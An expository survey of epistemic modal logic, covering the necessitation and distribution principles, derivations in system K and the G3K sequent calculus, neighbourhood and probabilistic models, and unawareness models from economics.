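The difference between axioms and assumptions matters when using epistemic logic to describe a situation. Suppose a modeller adds q to the axioms to record that the siren is sounding. Necessitation then yields Kq, KKq, and so on. If the description includes both the manual reader and the visitor, it follows that both know the siren is sounding and that each knows the other knows. If the modeller also adds ¬Kq, to record that the manual reader has not heard the siren, the system becomes inconsistent, even though q and ¬Kq are both true at w₁.

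Axioms about knowledge have the same effect. Adding Kp as an axiom makes KKp a theorem, so the agent knows that it knows p even in a logic without positive introspection.

*Knowing the Model* (2016) shows that a set of assumptions is closed under necessitation if and only if the assumptions entail that they are themselves common knowledge. A group has *common knowledge* of something if everyone in the group knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. So a modeller who adds an axiom to a system with necessitation is also assuming that the axiom is common knowledge among all the agents.

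That can change what the model predicts. In a puzzle that Fagin and colleagues discuss, children can see mud on each other's foreheads but not on their own. Suppose there are two children, Ann and Ben, and both are muddy. Both know that at least one of them is muddy. But Ann thinks she may be clean, in which case Ben would see no mud and would not know that at least one of them is muddy. Their father now announces that at least one of them is muddy and asks repeatedly whether they know if they are muddy. Both answer "no" the first time. Ann then reasons that if she were clean, Ben would have answered "yes", so she must be muddy. Ben reasons likewise, and both answer "yes" the second time.

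Without their father's announcement, the children would go on answering "no" forever. It would be a mistake to make "at least one child is muddy" an axiom from the start, even though it is true and both children know it. Necessitation would then also make Ann know that Ben knows it, and the model would wrongly predict that the children work out the answer without the announcement.

Contingent facts should therefore enter as local assumptions. For the manual reader at w₁, these are p, q, K(p→q), ¬Kp and ¬Kq, which are all true there. If the manual hangs on the wall where everyone can see everyone else reading it, it is reasonable to treat the rule p→q as an axiom, which corresponds to deleting w₂ from the model.

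Users of automated reasoning software now have to make this choice. In the format that *TPTP World Infrastructure for Non-classical Logics* (2025) describes, each formula in a problem has a label. By default, the label "axiom" makes the formula a global assumption, and "hypothesis" makes it a local one. If a user labels "the siren sounds" as an axiom, as would be natural in ordinary logic, then every agent in the problem knows that the siren sounds.

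## What can be proved from the two principles?

A derivation in system K is a finite list of formulas in which each formula is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. The derivations below use these short names for the axioms and rules.

| Name | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Taut | write down any tautology of propositional logic |
| Dist | write down any instance of K(φ→ψ)→(Kφ→Kψ) |
| MP | from φ and φ→ψ, infer ψ |
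| Nec | from φ, infer Kφ |

A tautology may contain the knowledge operator. For example, Kq∨¬Kq is a tautology because it has the form p∨¬p. "PL", for propositional logic, marks a line that follows from earlier lines by a tautology and one or more uses of MP. No derivation here starts from an assumption about a particular world, so every line is a theorem and Nec can apply to any of them. The dispute over the deduction theorem therefore does not arise.

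### Monotonicity and agglomeration

Monotonicity is the rule that if φ→ψ is a theorem, so is Kφ→Kψ.

1. φ→ψ (a theorem, by supposition)
2. K(φ→ψ) (1, Nec)
3. K(φ→ψ)→(Kφ→Kψ) (Dist)
4. Kφ→Kψ (2, 3, MP)

An agent who knows that the alarm is on also knows that the alarm is on or the siren is sounding, because p→(p∨q) is a tautology. The conditional in line 1 has to be a theorem and not merely true, as the visitor's case showed.

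The next derivation shows that an agent who knows a conjunction knows its first half.

1. (φ∧ψ)→φ (Taut)
2. K((φ∧ψ)→φ) (1, Nec)
3. K((φ∧ψ)→φ)→(K(φ∧ψ)→Kφ) (Dist)
4. K(φ∧ψ)→Kφ (2, 3, MP)

This proof applies monotonicity to a particular tautology. Fagin and colleagues need six lines to prove the same formula because they write the distribution axiom with "and" and have to convert it into the form with two arrows. They remark that even simple formulas have tedious proofs.

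Agglomeration goes in the other direction, from knowledge of two things separately to knowledge of their conjunction.

1. φ→(ψ→(φ∧ψ)) (Taut)
2. K(φ→(ψ→(φ∧ψ))) (1, Nec)
3. K(φ→(ψ→(φ∧ψ)))→(Kφ→K(ψ→(φ∧ψ))) (Dist)
4. Kφ→K(ψ→(φ∧ψ)) (2, 3, MP)
5. K(ψ→(φ∧ψ))→(Kψ→K(φ∧ψ)) (Dist)
6. Kφ→(Kψ→K(φ∧ψ)) (4, 5, PL)
7. (Kφ∧Kψ)→K(φ∧ψ) (6, PL)

In the first two derivations, the conditional that the agent had to know was always a theorem, so the agent knew it by Nec. Line 5 applies the distribution axiom to ψ→(φ∧ψ), which is not a theorem. In the alarm example, q→(p∧q) is false at w₃, where the siren sounds although the alarm is off. An agent who knows this conditional knows it because it knows p. So line 5 combines two things the agent has learned, whereas monotonicity combines only one such thing with a theorem.

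The last two derivations, along with the same derivation as the first but for ψ, prove that K(φ∧ψ) is equivalent to Kφ∧Kψ. So in system K it makes no difference whether we list an agent's knowledge item by item or as one long conjunction.

### Equivalent formulas

If φ↔ψ is a theorem, then φ→ψ and ψ→φ are theorems too, and applying monotonicity to each gives Kφ↔Kψ. Wen gives this derivation in six lines. This result lets us replace any formula inside K with a logically equivalent one, such as p→q with ¬q→¬p.

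Many textbooks start from an operator ◇ for possibility and define the other operator from it. In the logic of knowledge, ◇φ would mean that φ is consistent with what the agent knows, and Kφ would be short for ¬◇¬φ. Wen points out that the same axioms and rules are not enough for this version. They constrain ◇ only where a negation follows it, so they don't prove that ◇p is equivalent to ◇¬¬p.

Wen proves this with a deliberately odd truth clause, on which ◇φ is true at a world only if φ has the form ¬ψ and ψ is false at some accessible world. All the axioms and rules still hold. But in a model with a single world, which is accessible from itself and where p is true, ◇¬¬p is true and ◇p is false, because p does not begin with a negation sign. Adding the axiom ◇φ↔¬K¬φ solves the problem, and *Library-Grade Modal Logic* (Girlando and Montesi, 2026) also adds it when ◇ is the basic operator.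 Here K is the basic operator, so the axiom is just a definition.

### One rule in place of two principles

Monotonicity covers conclusions from one piece of knowledge. The general rule covers any finite number:

if (φ₁∧…∧φₙ)→ψ is a theorem, so is (Kφ₁∧…∧Kφₙ)→Kψ.

To derive it, we first need to know that K can move inwards past any number of arrows, that is, that

K(φ₁→(φ₂→…→(φₙ→ψ))) → (Kφ₁→(Kφ₂→…→(Kφₙ→Kψ)))

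is a theorem for every n. Fagin and colleagues leave this as an exercise. The proof is by induction on n. For n = 1 the formula is an instance of Dist. For larger n, write χ for φ₂→…→(φₙ→ψ), which has one antecedent fewer. Dist gives K(φ₁→χ)→(Kφ₁→Kχ), the induction hypothesis gives Kχ→(Kφ₂→…→(Kφₙ→Kψ)), and PL joins the two.

The general rule then takes six lines.

1. (φ₁∧…∧φₙ)→ψ (a theorem, by supposition)
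2. φ₁→(φ₂→…→(φₙ→ψ)) (1, PL)
3. K(φ₁→(φ₂→…→(φₙ→ψ))) (2, Nec)
4. K(φ₁→(φ₂→…→(φₙ→ψ)))→(Kφ₁→(Kφ₂→…→(Kφₙ→Kψ))) (by the induction above)
5. Kφ₁→(Kφ₂→…→(Kφₙ→Kψ)) (3, 4, MP)
6. (Kφ₁∧…∧Kφₙ)→Kψ (5, PL)

For any n, the proof uses necessitation once, in line 3. It uses the distribution axiom n times to derive line 4, once for each thing the agent knows.

A sudoku shows how much a single application can do. With 729 atoms, one for each digit in each cell, we can write the rules of the puzzle and the printed digits as formulas φ₁, …, φₙ. If the only solution has a 7 in the top left cell, then the conditional from φ₁∧…∧φₙ to "the top left cell holds a 7" is a tautology. By the general rule, anyone who knows the rules and the printed digits knows that the cell holds a 7. A harder puzzle does not need a longer derivation, because every tautology is an axiom and takes up one line. (In Hakli and Negri's version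 of system K, which has six propositional axiom schemes in place of Taut, the tautology needs a derivation of its own, and that may be very long.)

The general rule is equivalent to the two principles together. The derivation above shows that the rule follows from the principles. For the converse, assume Taut, MP and the general rule, but not Dist or Nec.

With n = 0 there are no antecedents, and the rule reduces to "if ψ is a theorem, so is Kψ", which is necessitation. With n = 2 we can derive the distribution axiom:

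1. ((φ→ψ)∧φ)→ψ (Taut)
2. (K(φ→ψ)∧Kφ)→Kψ (1, general rule)
3. K(φ→ψ)→(Kφ→Kψ) (2, PL)

So the cases n = 0 and n = 2 together yield all the others. The case n = 0 is needed because an agent who knew nothing would satisfy the rule for every n ≥ 1.

### A calculus with a single rule for knowledge

A derivation in system K is easy to check but hard to find, and it is harder still to show that none exists. Modus ponens causes the difficulty. If the last line is ψ, it may have been derived from φ and φ→ψ for any formula φ, so we cannot work backwards from ψ through a limited number of possibilities. Hakli and Negri therefore use a sequent calculus, which they call G3K.

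A *sequent* has the form Γ ⇒ Δ, where Γ and Δ are finite collections of formulas, either of which may be empty. It means that if every formula in Γ is true, at least one formula in Δ is true. The symbol ⇒ separates the two sides and is not part of any formula. Derivations begin with sequents that have the same atom on both sides, such as p, Γ ⇒ Δ, p, or that have a contradiction on the left. Each propositional connective has a rule for introducing it on the left and another for introducing it on the right. For → these are:

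- left: from Γ ⇒ Δ, φ and ψ, Γ ⇒ Δ, infer φ→ψ, Γ ⇒ Δ
- right: from φ, Γ ⇒ Δ, ψ, infer Γ ⇒ Δ, φ→ψ

The right rule moves an assumption into the antecedent of a conditional, so the deduction theorem is built into the calculus.

K has only one rule. Write KΓ for the result of putting K in front of every formula in Γ. The rule is:

from Γ ⇒ φ, infer KΓ, Θ ⇒ Δ, Kφ.

Θ and Δ stand for any further formulas that the conclusion may contain but that play no part in the inference. Without them, the rule leads from φ₁, …, φₙ ⇒ ψ to Kφ₁, …, Kφₙ ⇒ Kψ, which is the general rule of the previous subsection in different notation.

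Two restrictions keep the rule from proving too much. First, every formula to the left of ⇒ in the premise must get a K. If we could leave one unchanged, we could go from p ⇒ p to p ⇒ Kp, and the agent would know every truth. Second, the premise must have exactly one formula on the right. If it could have two, φ∨ψ ⇒ φ, ψ would lead to K(φ∨ψ) ⇒ Kφ, Kψ, and K would distribute over "or", which the example of the manual reader showed to be wrong.

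The distribution axiom has a short derivation in G3K.

1. φ ⇒ ψ, φ (same formula on both sides)
2. ψ, φ ⇒ ψ (same formula on both sides)
3. φ→ψ, φ ⇒ ψ (1, 2, left rule for →)
4. K(φ→ψ), Kφ ⇒ Kψ (3, rule for K)
5. K(φ→ψ) ⇒ Kφ→Kψ (4, right rule for →)
6. ⇒ K(φ→ψ)→(Kφ→Kψ) (5, right rule for →)

Lines 1 and 2 are starting points only if φ and ψ are atoms, but Hakli and Negri show that such sequents are derivable in the calculus for all formulas. Line 3 is modus ponens written as a sequent, and line 4 puts K in front of each formula in line 3.

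Necessitation is the case of the rule for K in which Γ is empty. From ⇒ φ, which means that φ holds without assumptions, we may infer ⇒ Kφ. G3K therefore needs no separate rule of necessitation, and the restriction to theorems, which a Hilbert-style system has to state separately, follows from the form of the rule for K.

### Cut elimination

G3K has no modus ponens. Its counterpart in a sequent calculus is the *cut* rule:

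from Γ ⇒ Δ, φ and φ, Γ′ ⇒ Δ′, infer Γ, Γ′ ⇒ Δ, Δ′.

Cut lets us prove a lemma φ and then use it. The lemma does not appear in the conclusion, so cut makes backward search difficult in the same way that modus ponens does. None of the rules of G3K causes this difficulty, since each formula in a premise is part of some formula in the conclusion. Hakli and Negri prove that every sequent derivable with cut is also derivable without it.

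The proof replaces each cut with cuts that are simpler or nearer the start of the derivation, until none remain. The case that matters most here is a cut on a formula Kφ that the rule for K has just introduced in both premises:

1. Γ ⇒ φ
2. KΓ, Θ ⇒ Δ, Kφ (1, rule for K)
3. φ, Γ′ ⇒ ψ
4. Kφ, KΓ′, Λ ⇒ Δ′, Kψ (3, rule for K)
5. KΓ, KΓ′, Θ, Λ ⇒ Δ, Δ′, Kψ (2, 4, cut on Kφ)

We can reach the same sequent by making the cut first and using the rule for K afterwards:

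1. Γ ⇒ φ
2. φ, Γ′ ⇒ ψ
3. Γ, Γ′ ⇒ ψ (1, 2, cut on φ)
4. KΓ, KΓ′, Θ, Λ ⇒ Δ, Δ′, Kψ (3, rule for K)

The new cut is on φ, which is shorter than Kφ. Formulas cannot get shorter forever, so the procedure must eventually stop.

For example, let r be "the neighbours are awake", and suppose an agent knows p, p→q and q→r. We can show that the agent knows r in two ways. We can first derive Kq from Kp and K(p→q), then use Kq as a lemma to derive Kr. Or we can derive r from p, p→q and q→r by propositional logic alone, then put K in front of each premise and the conclusion. Cut elimination turns the first argument into the second.

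If the rule for K brought in the cut formula only as one of the idle formulas in Θ or Δ, we apply the rule again to the same premise, leaving out the cut formula and adding whatever other idle formulas the conclusion needs.

### What system K cannot prove

We can now show that Kp does not follow from an atom p. Suppose the sequent p ⇒ Kp had a derivation without cut, and consider its last step.

1. The sequent is not a starting point, because it has no atom on both sides and no contradiction on the left.
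2. No propositional rule can have produced it, because it contains no propositional connective.
3. So the last step must have been the rule for K. The atom p on the left does not begin with K, so it must be an idle formula, and the premise must have been ⇒ p.
4. But ⇒ p is not a starting point either, and no rule has it as a conclusion.

Therefore p ⇒ Kp has no derivation. If cut were still among the rules, step 3 would fail, because the last step could have been a cut on any formula.

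The same method shows that two of the principles that system K leaves out cannot be derived in it. The truth axiom would need a derivation of Kp ⇒ p. This sequent is not a starting point, and the rule for K cannot produce it, because that rule always leaves a formula beginning with K on the right. Positive introspection would need a derivation of Kp ⇒ KKp. Only the rule for K could produce that sequent, from either p ⇒ Kp or ⇒ Kp. The first has no derivation, as we have just seen, and the second could come only from ⇒ p, which has none either.

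Backward search works for every formula. Each rule of G3K adds a connective or a K, so each premise is smaller than its conclusion. The search therefore always stops, either because it finds a derivation or because it has no possibilities left to try.

These results apply to system K only if G3K proves the same things. Hakli and Negri show that φ is a theorem of system K exactly when G3K derives ⇒ φ, and that the equivalence extends to derivations from assumptions, with necessitation restricted as in their solution to the dispute. Cut replaces modus ponens when they translate proofs from system K into G3K. For the converse, they justify G3K's rule for K inside system K. They join the formulas of Γ into one conjunction, apply necessitation and the distribution axiom, and then use agglomeration to get from Kφ₁, …, Kφₙ to knowledge of the conjunction. The results carry over to several agents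 if each agent has its own copy of the rule.

### Calculi that mention worlds

Negri (2005), in *Proof Analysis in Modal Logic*, takes a different approach and writes worlds into the sequents. In her calculus x:φ means that φ is true at x, and xRy means that y is accessible from x. The truth clause for K then splits into two rules:

- left: if x:Kφ and xRy are on the left, we may use y:φ as well;
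- right: from xRy, Γ ⇒ Δ, y:φ, infer Γ ⇒ Δ, x:Kφ, provided that y does not occur in the conclusion.

The proviso is Ludwig's requirement that the name of the accessible world be new. A derivation of the distribution axiom in this calculus, read from the bottom up, follows the semantic proof almost line for line. We take a new y accessible from x, bring φ→ψ and φ over to it, and conclude ψ there.

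Negri proves that necessitation is *admissible* in this calculus, meaning that whenever the calculus derives ⇒ x:φ, it also derives ⇒ x:Kφ. She therefore doesn't have to assume it, and no rule of the calculus is necessitation or contains it as a special case.

1. ⇒ x:φ (by supposition)
2. ⇒ y:φ (replace x with a new label y throughout the derivation)
3. xRy ⇒ y:φ (add an unused assumption)
4. ⇒ x:Kφ (3, right rule for K)

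The argument would fail if φ depended on an assumption about x. For example, relabelling x:p ⇒ x:p gives y:p ⇒ y:p, and the right rule does not apply because y would still occur on the left of the conclusion.

Negri considers it crucial that necessitation is admissible rather than a rule of the calculus, because adding it as a rule usually ruins a sequent calculus. Her approach also makes it easy to move to stronger logics. To get the truth axiom, for instance, we add a rule that lets us always assume xRx and leave the rules for K unchanged. She proves that cut is admissible in the basic calculus and in all such extensions.

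### Soundness and completeness

The earlier proofs from the semantics already establish the *soundness* of system K, meaning that every theorem is valid. *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (2015) presents the argument as an induction on the length of a derivation. Soundness implies that system K is consistent, because a contradiction is false at every world, so it is not valid and cannot be a theorem.

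*Completeness* is the converse, that every valid formula is a theorem. The canonical-model proof sketched earlier relies on two lemmas.

By the extension lemma, every consistent set of formulas is part of a maximal consistent set, so there are enough worlds. A set is consistent if no conjunction of finitely many of its members is refutable in system K. To prove the lemma, we list all the formulas in a sequence and go through them in order, adding each one to the set if the result is still consistent and skipping it otherwise. The final set is consistent because any inconsistency would involve only finitely many formulas and so would already have appeared at some finite stage. It is maximal because we considered every formula and skipped only those that would have caused an inconsistency.

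The existence lemma is the claim that if a world w does not contain Kψ, some world accessible from w does not contain ψ. Let S be the set of all formulas φ for which w contains Kφ. The earlier sketch showed in effect that S together with ¬ψ is consistent, since otherwise w would contain Kψ. The extension lemma then gives a world that contains ¬ψ and all of S. This world is accessible from w because it contains all of S.

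In the sketch, necessitation and repeated use of distribution put K in front of each formula in a theorem. This amounts to one application of the general rule, and the completeness proof uses the two principles nowhere else. The rest of the proof needs only tautologies, modus ponens and the definition of accessibility. Since the general rule is equivalent to the two principles together, the proof needs exactly what they provide.

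Soundness and completeness together mean that **system K proves exactly the formulas that are valid in all possible-worlds models**. A formula with a countermodel therefore has no derivation in system K. For example, the case of the agent who hears only that the siren is silent is a countermodel to (Kφ→Kψ)→K(φ→ψ), so system K cannot prove that formula.

### A finite version

The canonical model has infinitely many worlds, each an infinite set of formulas, but a finite model is enough to show that a particular formula is not a theorem. *Growing a Modular Framework for Modal Systems* follows a strategy from George Boolos's textbook *The Logic of Provability*, in which each world contains only parts of the formula being tested or their negations, with exactly one of the two for each part. A formula with k parts, counting itself, needs at most 2ᵏ worlds.

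Take p→Kp. Its parts are p, Kp and p→Kp itself. The first two settle the third, which leaves four consistent combinations.

| World | p | Kp | p→Kp | Accessible worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | true | true | true | a, b |
| b | true | false | false | a, b, c, d |
| c | false | true | true | a, b |
| d | false | false | true | a, b, c, d |

A world that contains Kp has access only to worlds that contain p, and every other world has access to all worlds. At b, p is true, but Kp is false because p is false at the accessible worlds c and d, so p→Kp fails. At c, the agent "knows" something false, which System K permits because the truth axiom is not one of its theorems.

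Because of the 2ᵏ bound, one can also decide whether a formula is a theorem by checking every model up to that size. This would be far too slow for long formulas, and backward search in a sequent calculus is a much better method.

### Machine-checked proofs

Several groups have checked the theorem with a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from its basic rules. Asta Halkjær From (2018), in *Epistemic Logic: Completeness of Modal Logics*, formalised the soundness and completeness of system K in the proof assistant Isabelle, basing the completeness proof on the one by Fagin and colleagues. The 2025 version of From's formalisation covers countably many agents, which fits the extension lemma, since that lemma requires listing all the formulas in a sequence. It also includes extensions of system K up to S5. *Stalnaker's Epistemic Logic in Isabelle/HOL* (2024)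 applied From's general strategy to a logic between S4 and S5.

*Formalizing Strong Completeness of Normal Modal Logic* (SnO2WMaN, 2024) reports a stronger result, formalized in the proof assistant Lean, for system K and its usual extensions. Strong completeness covers derivations from premises as well as theorems. If ψ is true wherever all the formulas in a set Γ are true, then ψ is derivable from Γ, even if Γ is infinite.

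*Growing a Modular Framework for Modal Systems* describes a library for a third proof assistant, HOL Light. The library's definition of derivability applies necessitation only to formulas derived from no hypotheses, as Hakli and Negri recommend. The library proves completeness by the finite method for system K and three stronger logics. It can also search for a derivation automatically and construct a countermodel if the search fails. The completeness proof uses Boolos's strategy because the usual canonical model does not work for one of the four logics, the provability logic GL. Most of the proof is the same for all four, and only the accessibility relation had to be written afresh for each. Bilotta, Maggesi and Perini Brogi later refined the proof and extended it to further logics in *A Modular Proof of Semantic Completeness for Normal Systems*.

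More recent work mostly takes system K as a starting point. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) formalises GL in Lean using axioms, sequents and models, and includes a machine-checked proof of Solovay's theorem, which connects GL with what arithmetic can prove about its own proofs. Girlando and Montesi complain that there are now too many separate formalisations, a "zoo" with each defining the same syntax and semantics again. Their contribution to Lean's shared computer science library defines system K semantically, as the set of formulas valid on all frames, and they leave proof systems for future work.

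## Can an operator obey one principle and break the other?

An operator can obey either principle and break the other. Both principles hold in every possible-worlds model, so we need a more general kind of model to find examples.

### Models that list what the agent knows

A *neighbourhood model* has worlds and a valuation but no accessibility relation. Instead, it has a function N that lists, for each world w, the propositions the agent knows there. A proposition here is a set of worlds, and N(w) can be any collection of such sets. The truth clause for K becomes:

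Kφ is true at w if |φ| is in N(w),

where |φ| is again the set of worlds where φ is true. According to Pacuit (2007), in *Neighborhood Semantics for Modal Logic*, Dana Scott and Richard Montague invented these models independently. For more than fifteen years after 1971, logicians studied the resulting logics mainly for their mathematical interest, since they seemed to have no applications.

We can turn any possible-worlds model into a neighbourhood model by letting N(w) contain every set that includes all the worlds accessible from w. For the manual reader, N(w₁) contains {w₁, w₃, w₄} and the set of all four worlds, so at w₁ the reader knows two of the alarm model's sixteen propositions.

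Most lists do not come from an accessibility relation, and they can violate most of system K. But every neighbourhood model satisfies the rule that if φ↔ψ is a theorem, so is Kφ↔Kψ. Equivalent formulas are true at the same worlds, so |φ| and |ψ| are the same set, which is either in N(w) or not. The logic E consists of this rule, the tautologies and modus ponens, and Pacuit proves that its theorems are exactly the formulas valid in all neighbourhood models. E is still an idealisation, because an agent who knows one tautology knows them all.

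Three further principles each match a condition on the lists. In the table, W is the set of all worlds and ⊤ is any tautology.

| Principle | Condition on every list N(w) |
|---|---|
| Monotonicity: if φ→ψ is a theorem, so is Kφ→Kψ | if X is in N(w), so is every set that includes X |
| Agglomeration: (Kφ∧Kψ)→K(φ∧ψ) | if X and Y are in N(w), so is their overlap X∩Y |
| Knowledge of the trivial truth: K⊤ | W is in N(w) |

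For agglomeration, suppose |φ| and |ψ| are in N(w). By the condition, their intersection, |φ∧ψ|, is also in N(w). Conversely, if some N(w) contains X and Y but not X∩Y, we can make p true at exactly the worlds in X and q true at exactly the worlds in Y. Then Kp and Kq are true at w, but K(p∧q) is false.

Monotonicity and agglomeration yield the distribution axiom without necessitation:

1. ((φ→ψ)∧φ)→ψ (Taut)
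2. K((φ→ψ)∧φ)→Kψ (1, monotonicity)
3. (K(φ→ψ)∧Kφ)→K((φ→ψ)∧φ) (agglomeration)
4. (K(φ→ψ)∧Kφ)→Kψ (2, 3, PL)
5. K(φ→ψ)→(Kφ→Kψ) (4, PL)

Necessitation follows from K⊤. If φ is a theorem, so is φ↔⊤, and Kφ is then equivalent to K⊤. Adding all three principles to E therefore gives at least system K, and no more, because system K already proves all three.

A list that meets all three conditions is a *filter*. If a model has finitely many worlds, every filter comes from an accessibility relation, but this is not true of infinite models. In one of Pacuit's examples, the worlds are the numbers between −1 and 1, which we can think of as possible errors in a measurement. For every positive whole number n, the agent knows that the error is between −1/n and 1/n, and it knows whatever follows from any one of these facts. Both principles hold. But 0 is the only number in all the intervals, so if the agent's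 knowledge came from an accessibility relation, the agent would know that the error is exactly 0. It does not know this, because no single interval rules out every other number.

### An agent who knows nothing

Let every N(w) be empty, so that Kφ is false at every world for every φ. The distribution axiom is true, because K(φ→ψ) is always false. Necessitation fails, because p∨¬p is a theorem and K(p∨¬p) is false. We therefore cannot derive necessitation from the distribution axiom and propositional logic. Adding the truth axiom and positive introspection would not change this, because they are also conditionals with false antecedents here.

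The agent can be ignorant at only some worlds. *Hypersequent calculi for non-normal modal and deontic logics* (2020) describes models with an accessibility relation and "non-normal" worlds, where Kφ is false for every φ. Monotonicity and agglomeration hold in these models, but K⊤ can fail. For example, the agent might be awake at the normal worlds and unconscious at the others.

A monotone operator can break necessitation only if there is a world where the agent knows nothing. Every formula implies ⊤, so an agent who knows anything at a world also knows ⊤ there.

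Without monotonicity, an agent can know something, obey distribution and still break necessitation. Suppose there are two worlds, w and v, where N(w) contains only {w} and N(v) is empty. If Kφ is true at w, then φ is false at v, so φ→ψ is true at v and K(φ→ψ) is false at w. The agent therefore never knows both φ and φ→ψ, and the distribution axiom cannot fail. If p is true only at w, the agent knows p there but not p∨¬p, so necessitation fails. This model is a counterexample to a lemma in Pacuit's notes. The lemma implies that adding the distribution axiom to E is enough to derive monotonicity, but the derivation also needs necessitation. The model is artificial, but awareness models, discussed later, satisfy distribution without necessitation in a more natural way.

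### An agent who does not combine two pieces of knowledge

In the opposite case, another agent at w₁ in the alarm model has learned p from the panel and p→q from the manual. This agent knows everything that follows from either one alone, but has never combined them. N(w₁) contains the five sets that include {w₁, w₂}, where p is true, or {w₁, w₃, w₄}, where p→q is true. At the other worlds, the agent knows only W.

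The siren sounds at w₁ and w₃, but {w₁, w₃} is not one of the five sets, so Kq is false at w₁ and the distribution axiom fails. Necessitation holds because W is on every list. Monotonicity and the truth axiom also hold, so these three principles do not imply the distribution axiom unless we add agglomeration.

The distribution axiom can also fail because monotonicity is missing. Pacuit gives a model with three worlds in which the agent knows only p, which is true at one world, and W, which is true at all three. If q is true at the p-world and one other, then p→q is true at all three worlds, so the agent knows it. The agent does not know q, even though it knows the conjunction of p and p→q.

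Agglomeration often fails for operators other than knowledge. In a game that Pacuit describes, Ann moves left or right, and Bob then chooses between two outcomes. If Ann moves left, p will be true whatever Bob does, and if she moves right, q will be true whatever he does. Either way, Bob can stop p and q from both being true. If K meant "Ann can force it to be true that", Kp and Kq would be true and K(p∧q) would be false.

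### High probability

A natural operator that obeys necessitation but breaks distribution is "it is at least 0.9 probable that". Suppose an agent assigns these probabilities to the four alarm worlds:

| World | p (alarm on) | q (siren sounds) | p→q | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | true | true | true | 0.8 |
| w₂ | true | false | false | 0.1 |
| w₃ | false | true | true | 0 |
| w₄ | false | false | true | 0.1 |

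Both p and p→q have probability 0.9, but q has probability only 0.8. Necessitation holds because every theorem has probability 1. Monotonicity holds because a weaker proposition is true at every world where the stronger one is true, so it is at least as probable.

There is a limit to how improbable q can be. If q is false, then p or p→q must be false too. The probability that q is false is therefore at most the sum of the probabilities that p is false and that p→q is false. This gives the general bound

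P(q) ≥ P(p) + P(p→q) − 1.

The two sides differ by the probability that q is true and p is false. In this example, that is the probability of w₃, which is 0, so q has the lowest probability the bound allows, 0.9 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.8.

If p and p→q both have probability 1, so does q. With any lower threshold, distribution can fail. In *Belief as Willingness to Bet*, van Eijck and Renne (2014) count an agent as believing φ if φ's probability is above a threshold c, and they prove that distribution can fail for every rational c between 0 and 1. In their example, c is 0.9 and three horses are racing. Horse 2 has a 0.9 chance of winning, and the others have 0.05 each. "Horse 1 will lose" and "if horse 1 loses, horse 2 will win" both have probability 0.95, so the agent believes them. But "horse 2 will win" has a probability of exactly 0.9, which is not above the threshold, so the agent doesn't believe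 it.

The title refers to bets. An agent who can stake $9 to collect $10 can expect a profit from betting on either of the first two statements but would only break even on the third, so it is reasonable for the agent to treat the third differently. Van Eijck and Renne also prove that if φ→ψ has probability 1 and the agent believes φ, then the agent believes ψ, so distribution fails only when the implication is uncertain.

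Some authors do call high probability a kind of knowledge. According to *Robust EP*, Henry Kyburg and Choh Man Teng's 2002 logic of "risky knowledge" accepts a sentence if the probability that it is false is at most some small number ε. Their logic is EMN, which is E with monotonicity and K⊤ but not agglomeration. EMN does not capture everything about thresholds. For example, it does not rule out accepting both φ and ¬φ, which is impossible at a threshold of 0.9. Van Eijck and Renne credit Lenzen with finding a complete set of principles for "more probable than not", but they left the question open for higher thresholds.

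### The lottery and the preface

Kyburg's lottery paradox of 1961 shows that adding agglomeration to threshold belief can lead to contradictory beliefs. Suppose a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one will win. Each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing. If that is enough for belief, we should believe of each ticket that it will lose. By agglomeration, we should then believe that they will all lose, although we are certain that one will win.

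Kyburg gave up agglomeration. Distribution must then be given up too, because it implies agglomeration when combined with necessitation, and necessitation causes no problem here. At a threshold of 0.9, a lottery with ten tickets is enough to produce the paradox. Nine beliefs are too few, because the probability that at least one of them is false is at most 0.9, so they can all be true.

David Makinson's preface paradox of 1965 does not depend on a lottery. An author has checked and believes every statement in a book, but writes in the preface that the book surely contains mistakes. These beliefs cannot all be true, yet the author seems reasonable. If the book has 300 statements, each with an independent 0.99 probability of being true, the probability that they are all true is only about 0.05. Van Eijck and Renne point out that it is generally not paradoxical for a conjunction to be less probable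 than each of its parts.

One reply is that knowledge is not the same as high probability. Before the draw, you do not know that your ticket will lose, however many tickets there are, so agglomeration for knowledge has nothing to combine. In the preface case, if the author knows every statement in the book, then every statement is true, so the author cannot also know that the book contains a mistake. Defenders of agglomeration can similarly say that we are nearly certain a ticket will lose but do not fully believe it.

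I find this reply convincing as a defence of distribution against the two paradoxes, but it leaves open how much risk knowledge allows. Van Eijck and Renne reserve K for probability 1, and K then obeys all the S5 principles. But few of the things we ordinarily say we know are that certain, since even the light on the alarm panel could be faulty. If knowledge allows some risk, the risk may build up when we reason from many premises, which is a problem even for a perfect reasoner.

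van Ditmarsch and Kuijer, in *Knowledge Without Complete Certainty*, take another approach. Their agent knows φ if φ is true in a "sufficiently large" set of accessible worlds, and a filter determines which sets are large enough. Any two such sets have an overlap that is also large enough, which is not true of sets with a probability of at least 0.9. Knowledge can therefore allow exceptions without breaking distribution. But in a finite model, a filter contains every set that includes some fixed core of worlds, so the agent in effect ignores all the worlds outside the core.

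### Economists' models without necessitation

In the economists' models, necessitation is the equation KΩ = Ω, where Ω is the event containing every world. Some recent models drop it to make room for *unawareness*, which is not having thought of something at all. They are responding to a theorem that Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini published in 1998. It makes three assumptions about an agent who is unaware of an event E:

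- the agent is unaware of being unaware of E;
- the agent does not know that it does not know E;
- no one can ever know that they are unaware of E.

Let U be the event that the agent is unaware of E. An agent who is unaware of E is also unaware of U, by the first assumption. It therefore does not know that it does not know U, by the second assumption applied to U. But U is never known, by the third assumption, so "the agent does not know U" is true at every world and is the event Ω. This means that an agent who is unaware of E does not know Ω, which contradicts necessitation. If necessitation and the three assumptions all hold, no agent is unaware of any event.

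In *Revisiting the state-space model of unawareness*, Rathke (2024) avoids the contradiction by changing the definition of knowledge. The agent knows E if E contains every world the agent considers possible *and* there is at least one such world. Distribution still holds, by the earlier proof with sets. Necessitation fails only at worlds where the agent considers no world possible, and there the agent knows nothing. This differs considerably from ordinary unawareness, since someone who has never thought of a certain kind of fraud may still know what time it is.

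Rathke lists positive introspection among the properties of the new operator, but this property fails in the paper's example. At world d, the agent considers all four worlds possible and so knows Ω. One of those worlds is c, where the agent knows nothing, so at d the agent does not know that it knows Ω.

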